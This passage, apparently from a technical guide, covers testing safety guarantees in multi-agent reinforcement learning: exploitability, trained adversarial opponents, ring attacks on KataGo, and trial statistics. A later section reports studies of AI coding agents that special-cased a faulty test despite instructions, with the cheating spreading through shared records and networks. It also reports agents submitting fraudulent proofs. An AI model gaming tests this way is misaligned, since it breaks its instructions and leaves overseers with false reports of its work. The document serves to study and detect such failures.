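| General-sum game, standard learning rules (D'Andrea and Light) | Approach to the set of MBCCEs | Finite game; for actor-critic, random play can reach every state | Bans; penalties can limit the worst case |
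| Risk-averse, partly random players (Zhang and Mazumdar) | Global convergence to a unique equilibrium | Two players, enough caution and randomness, γ below a threshold | Bans |
| Zero-sum convex Markov game (Kalogiannis and colleagues) | Nash equilibrium in polynomial time | Finite game, runs can start in every state | Bans and soft caps |
| Potential game with concave objectives (Barakat and colleagues) | Nash equilibrium, 4 times the exact updates to halve the error | Finite game, runs can start in every state | Bans and soft caps |
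| Controller, disturbance and critic (MAGICS) | Local convergence to a Stackelberg equilibrium | Close start, suitable learning rates, unbiased gradients | Worst-case safety as an objective, with no guarantee that the result is safe |

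## Testing whether a trained agent matches its guarantee

Convergence theorems rarely cover the agents that engineers want to deploy, so evidence that these agents are safe has to come from tests. A tester should check whether the system meets the theorem's assumptions, train new opponents against the finished policy, measure constraint violations in detail, and then change the test conditions.

### Compare the system with the theorem

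The tester lists every assumption of the theorem and marks whether the system meets it. For a robot trained with the SAC version of MAGICS, the list might look like this.

| Assumption | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training starts close to the equilibrium | Unknown | Nobody knows where the equilibrium is |
| The disturbance learns fast enough compared with the controller | Unknown | The required ratio depends on second derivatives at the equilibrium |
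| The critic's steps shrink faster than the other players' | Easy to check | It is a setting in the training program |
| Gradient errors average to zero | Doubtful | The method approximates second derivatives |

If training broke one of the theorem's assumptions, the theorem is no longer evidence that the agent is safe. The agent may still be safe, but only the tests can justify deploying it.

The tester should also check that the theorem covers the policy that will be deployed, not just the average of all policies from training. Deployment can change the policy, since some programs sample actions from it during training but afterwards always take the most probable one. In the choice between Fast and Slow, a policy that goes fast with probability 0.51 barely exceeds the cap of 0.5. If the deployed robot always takes the more probable action, it goes fast every time, which is twice the cap.

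### Train new opponents against a frozen policy

In a two-player zero-sum game, exploitability measures how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium. If J is player 1's expected return, then

exploitability = ½ · [ max over π₁′ of J(π₁′, π₂) − min over π₂′ of J(π₁, π₂′) ].

In each term, one player plays a best response to the other's policy. The result is zero exactly when the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, two players who always choose rock have an exploitability of 1, and two who choose at random have an exploitability of 0.

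*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) computed exploitability exactly for five games in which the players face millions of distinct situations. Go and driving are far too large for exact computation. For such problems, the tester freezes the policy and trains a new opponent against it. Only the opponent is learning, so the tester can use ordinary reinforcement learning. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) added a tree search to this approach.

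The new opponent's winnings are only a lower bound on exploitability, because a badly trained opponent can win much less than a best response, which wins the most possible. Timbers and colleagues measured the shortfall on simple poker strategies with known weaknesses. Against a player that always calls, the new opponent won 69% of what a best response would win, while an older method designed for poker won 99%. Against a player that acts at random, the new opponent won 99% and the older method won 65%.

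In chess, an opponent learned to beat an early version of a program but not later versions. The finished program was still beatable, since it could not beat the stronger settings of Stockfish, a standard chess engine. The opponent probably failed against the later versions because it never won a game and so had nothing to learn from.

A tester should therefore train several opponents and report the best result any of them achieves. Some should start from random weights, some from a copy of the policy under test, and some from attackers that beat earlier versions of that policy. If position matters, the tester should train a separate opponent for each position, as in *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which tests an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker.

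Repeating the test on earlier checkpoints shows whether training is making progress. In *GARIP* (2026), fresh opponents won 52%, 35% and 28% of games against successive checkpoints of an agent for Animal Shogi, a small board game. A decline like this is expected when training converges. In the board game Hex, the opponents' win rate stayed at 93%.

Each training run also needs its own test. Rudolph and colleagues found that, under several settings, one algorithm reached a Nash equilibrium from some random seeds but not others. Across 7,000 runs, neural-network versions of methods with convergence proofs did no better than ordinary policy gradient methods. This suggests that a proof for the original method is weak evidence about its neural-network version.

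Matches against existing opponents are not enough to test an agent's guarantee. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a brittle agent can do well in them by learning only those opponents' flaws. Even a strong opponent may fail to exploit an agent's weakness. In a small poker game, a player very close to equilibrium won only 30% as much from a weak agent as a best response would have.

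Low exploitability doesn't imply safety either. In the mixed equilibrium of the merging game, the cars still crash in 8.2% of merges. The tester should also train an opponent that is rewarded only for causing violations. Against a car that goes with probability 2/7, this opponent would always go, and the crash rate would rise to 28.6%.

### Measure violations by run, state and seed

Violations during training need to be recorded separately from violations after it, and the main figure should come from the policy that will be deployed, which is usually the last iterate.

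*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports 82,620 experiments on groups of cooperating agents. The final checkpoint was significantly worse than the one with the best combined score for normal performance, robustness and recovery. Some of this difference is expected, because the researchers used the same score to select the best checkpoint. An engineer who selects a checkpoint this way should test it again on cases not used in the selection.

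Recording the state each run started in can reveal why an agent violates its safety constraints. Suppose an agent fails in 20 of 1,000 runs, and all 20 started in states from which no policy could have stayed safe. More training won't help, so the engineer has to keep the system out of those states.

Averages over seeds can also mislead. If four trained policies never fail and a fifth fails in 10% of runs, the average failure rate is 2%, but none of the five fails at that rate.

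*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021) introduced MACPO and the first public benchmarks for safe multi-agent learning. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists other test environments, including driving simulators. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) and similar benchmarks mostly report averages. On its task with a running robot controlled by two agents, MACPO earned a reward of 2,470 at a cost of 32, and MAPPO-Lagrangian earned 1,751 at a cost of 0.3. These figures help to compare methods, but an average cost of 32 could come from small violations in every run or severe violations in a few. Many of the tasks also divide one robot among agents with a shared goal, so they can't show how an agent behaves towards a rival.

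Agents with a perfect safety score on a benchmark can also violate their constraints under attack. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested six agents that controlled simulated robot hands. Random sensor noise left MAPPO-Lagrangian's safety cost at zero. When three of the agents received noise designed to cause violations, the cost rose to 21.4 but the reward did not fall, so an operator monitoring only the reward would have missed the attack.

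### How many trials are enough?

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction p of independent trials. It then completes n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the upper bound on p at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.99%. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. A bound of 0.01% takes 29,956 trials without a failure, and even that may be too weak, since a fleet that makes 100,000 trips a day could still have ten failures a day.

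Only independent trials count in the formula. If a tester runs 30 trials on each of ten roads, and the road alone determines whether the agent fails, only ten trials are independent and the bound is 26%. The same applies to training runs. Five seeds that all produce a safe policy are compatible with 45% of seeds producing an unsafe one.

Testing many versions also weakens the result. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 trials. If an engineer tests 20 such agents, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. The version that passes needs a new set of trials.

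The bound applies only to cases drawn the same way as the test cases, and an adversary doesn't draw cases at random. If one situation in a million makes the agent fail, random testing will probably miss it, but an adversary who can create that situation can make the agent fail every time.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) patched KataGo, a superhuman Go program, against an attacker they had trained. The patched program won all 1,000 games against that attacker, which bounds its loss rate in that matchup at 0.3%. They then trained a new attacker, which won all 1,048 of its games against the patched program playing without search.

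### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

Go should be a favourable case for self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself. It is a two-player zero-sum game with fixed rules, and KataGo plays it far better than any human. If a program played an equilibrium strategy, no opponent could expect to win more than half their games against it, provided both sides played each colour equally often.

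Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained a new network against it. The attacker could query KataGo's network for its likely moves but had no access to its weights. It trained first against early versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones that searched more positions before each move.

Their earliest attacker tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after using 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training. This was arguably a technicality, and a simple rule about when to pass prevented it.

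The next attacker, which is much harder to dismiss, lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched program when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough for superhuman play, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, sometimes until one move before the capture.

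This attacker loses to human amateurs, so win rates don't put the players in a consistent order, and a high ranking doesn't show that a program is close to equilibrium. A Go expert on the team learned the attacker's strategy from the game records and won over 90% of games against a KataGo bot online.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first came from KataGo's developer, who had added examples of the ring attack to its training. For the second, the team alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. The table shows how often newly trained attackers won.

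| Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Example positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Example positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Example positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker with the 81% win rate won only 4% of games when the defender searched 4,096 positions, and *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary, reports that the 65% rate fell to 27% at 65,536 positions. But the nine-round defender learned to resist the attackers it had met without learning the general idea behind their attacks, which a human can explain to a novice. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's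 developer confirmed that the attack on the vision transformer was one of these variations.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies an adversary that removes some of a self-play agent's available actions. The adversary's advantage over random removal grew from 2.2 times in a poker game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. Removing actions changes the rules of the game, so this test doesn't measure exploitability, but the result suggests that random tests become less informative as games get larger.

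### Change the partners, the disturbance and the judge

Agents that trained together may be safe only with each other. Suppose two training runs of the merging game reach opposite equilibria. In run A the left car always goes, and in run B the right car always goes. Neither pair crashes in its own tests. But if the left car from run A meets the right car from run B, they crash every time. Testers should therefore mix agents from different runs and include partners that make mistakes.

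Tests need to vary the kind of disturbance as well as its strength. Li and colleagues tested 13 kinds and found that robustness to one often didn't carry over to another. Agents that coped with small errors in everyone's actions could fail when a single agent received bad sensor readings. Good performance in normal conditions predicted robustness to mild disturbances much better than robustness to severe ones. The researchers tested recovery separately, by starting runs from the state in which a disturbance had left the agents.

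If a robot was trained with pushes of up to 50 newtons, a tester might try pushes of 50, 60, 75 and 100 newtons. The guarantee doesn't cover the larger pushes, but testing them can show whether failures increase gradually or suddenly above the limit.

With language models, the tester should score the same replies with a judge that wasn't used in training and have people check a sample. MAGIC's defender, for example, scored much better with its training judge than with another.

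### Agents that behave differently in groups

An agent that passes every test alone can still misbehave in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The agents had instructions not to special-case the tests and to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified.

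In the main model tested, 7% of agents working alone cheated. When agents could see a shared record in which a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated. The models' weights never changed, so the difference came entirely from what the agents saw.

Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record copied it. A warning from an honest teammate worked well when the record didn't label the cheat, and 20% of agents cheated. With the same warning, 82% cheated when the record showed the cheat as accepted.

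Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent saw the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when honest agents stayed silent. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. This comparison is weaker evidence of copying than the experiments with planted records, because neighbours worked on the same problem and may have cheated for the same reason.

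Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems. Most of the experiments began with a planted cheat, so they don't show how often cheating would start in ordinary use.

There are similar reports from outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes fraudulent proofs that spread through a shared library. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* gives a more cautious account of another incident, in which the agents that found a message board about cheating had probably already been looking for ways to cheat.

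Testers therefore have to test the group as a whole, with the shared records and messages it will have in use. Each group also counts as one trial in the statistics, so twelve networks without a failure would count as 12 independent trials, not 3,072, and would give an upper bound of only 22% on the failure rate per network.

### Symptoms, causes and checks

A tester can spot some problems before any formal test by plotting each training run separately. *ApproxED* (2023) notes that earlier methods for finding equilibria usually cycle or diverge, and both patterns show up in these plots.

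| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The price on violations oscillates | The policy and the price keep overreacting to each other | Plot single runs and test several late checkpoints |
| Win rates cycle, and new versions lose to old ones | Training is circling the equilibrium | Play all checkpoints against one another and train fresh opponents against several |
| Violations cluster in a few states | Those states may be infeasible | Try to stay safe from them with a controller trained only for safety |
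| The average cost meets the cap, but a few runs are disastrous | The cap limits only the average | Report the worst runs and the full distribution |
| The trained attacker rarely succeeds | The defender is strong, or the attacker has stopped learning | Compare it with untrained and newly trained attackers |
| Training settles quickly and the disturbance does little harm | The disturbance learned too slowly | Freeze the controller and train a new disturbance |
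| Agents are safe together but crash with new partners | Different runs reached different equilibria | Mix agents from separate runs |
| Results are good with only one judge | The defender benefits from that judge's errors | Use another judge and human review |
| Many agents fail at once | They copy one another or share a weakness | Test whole groups, and vary what agents can see |
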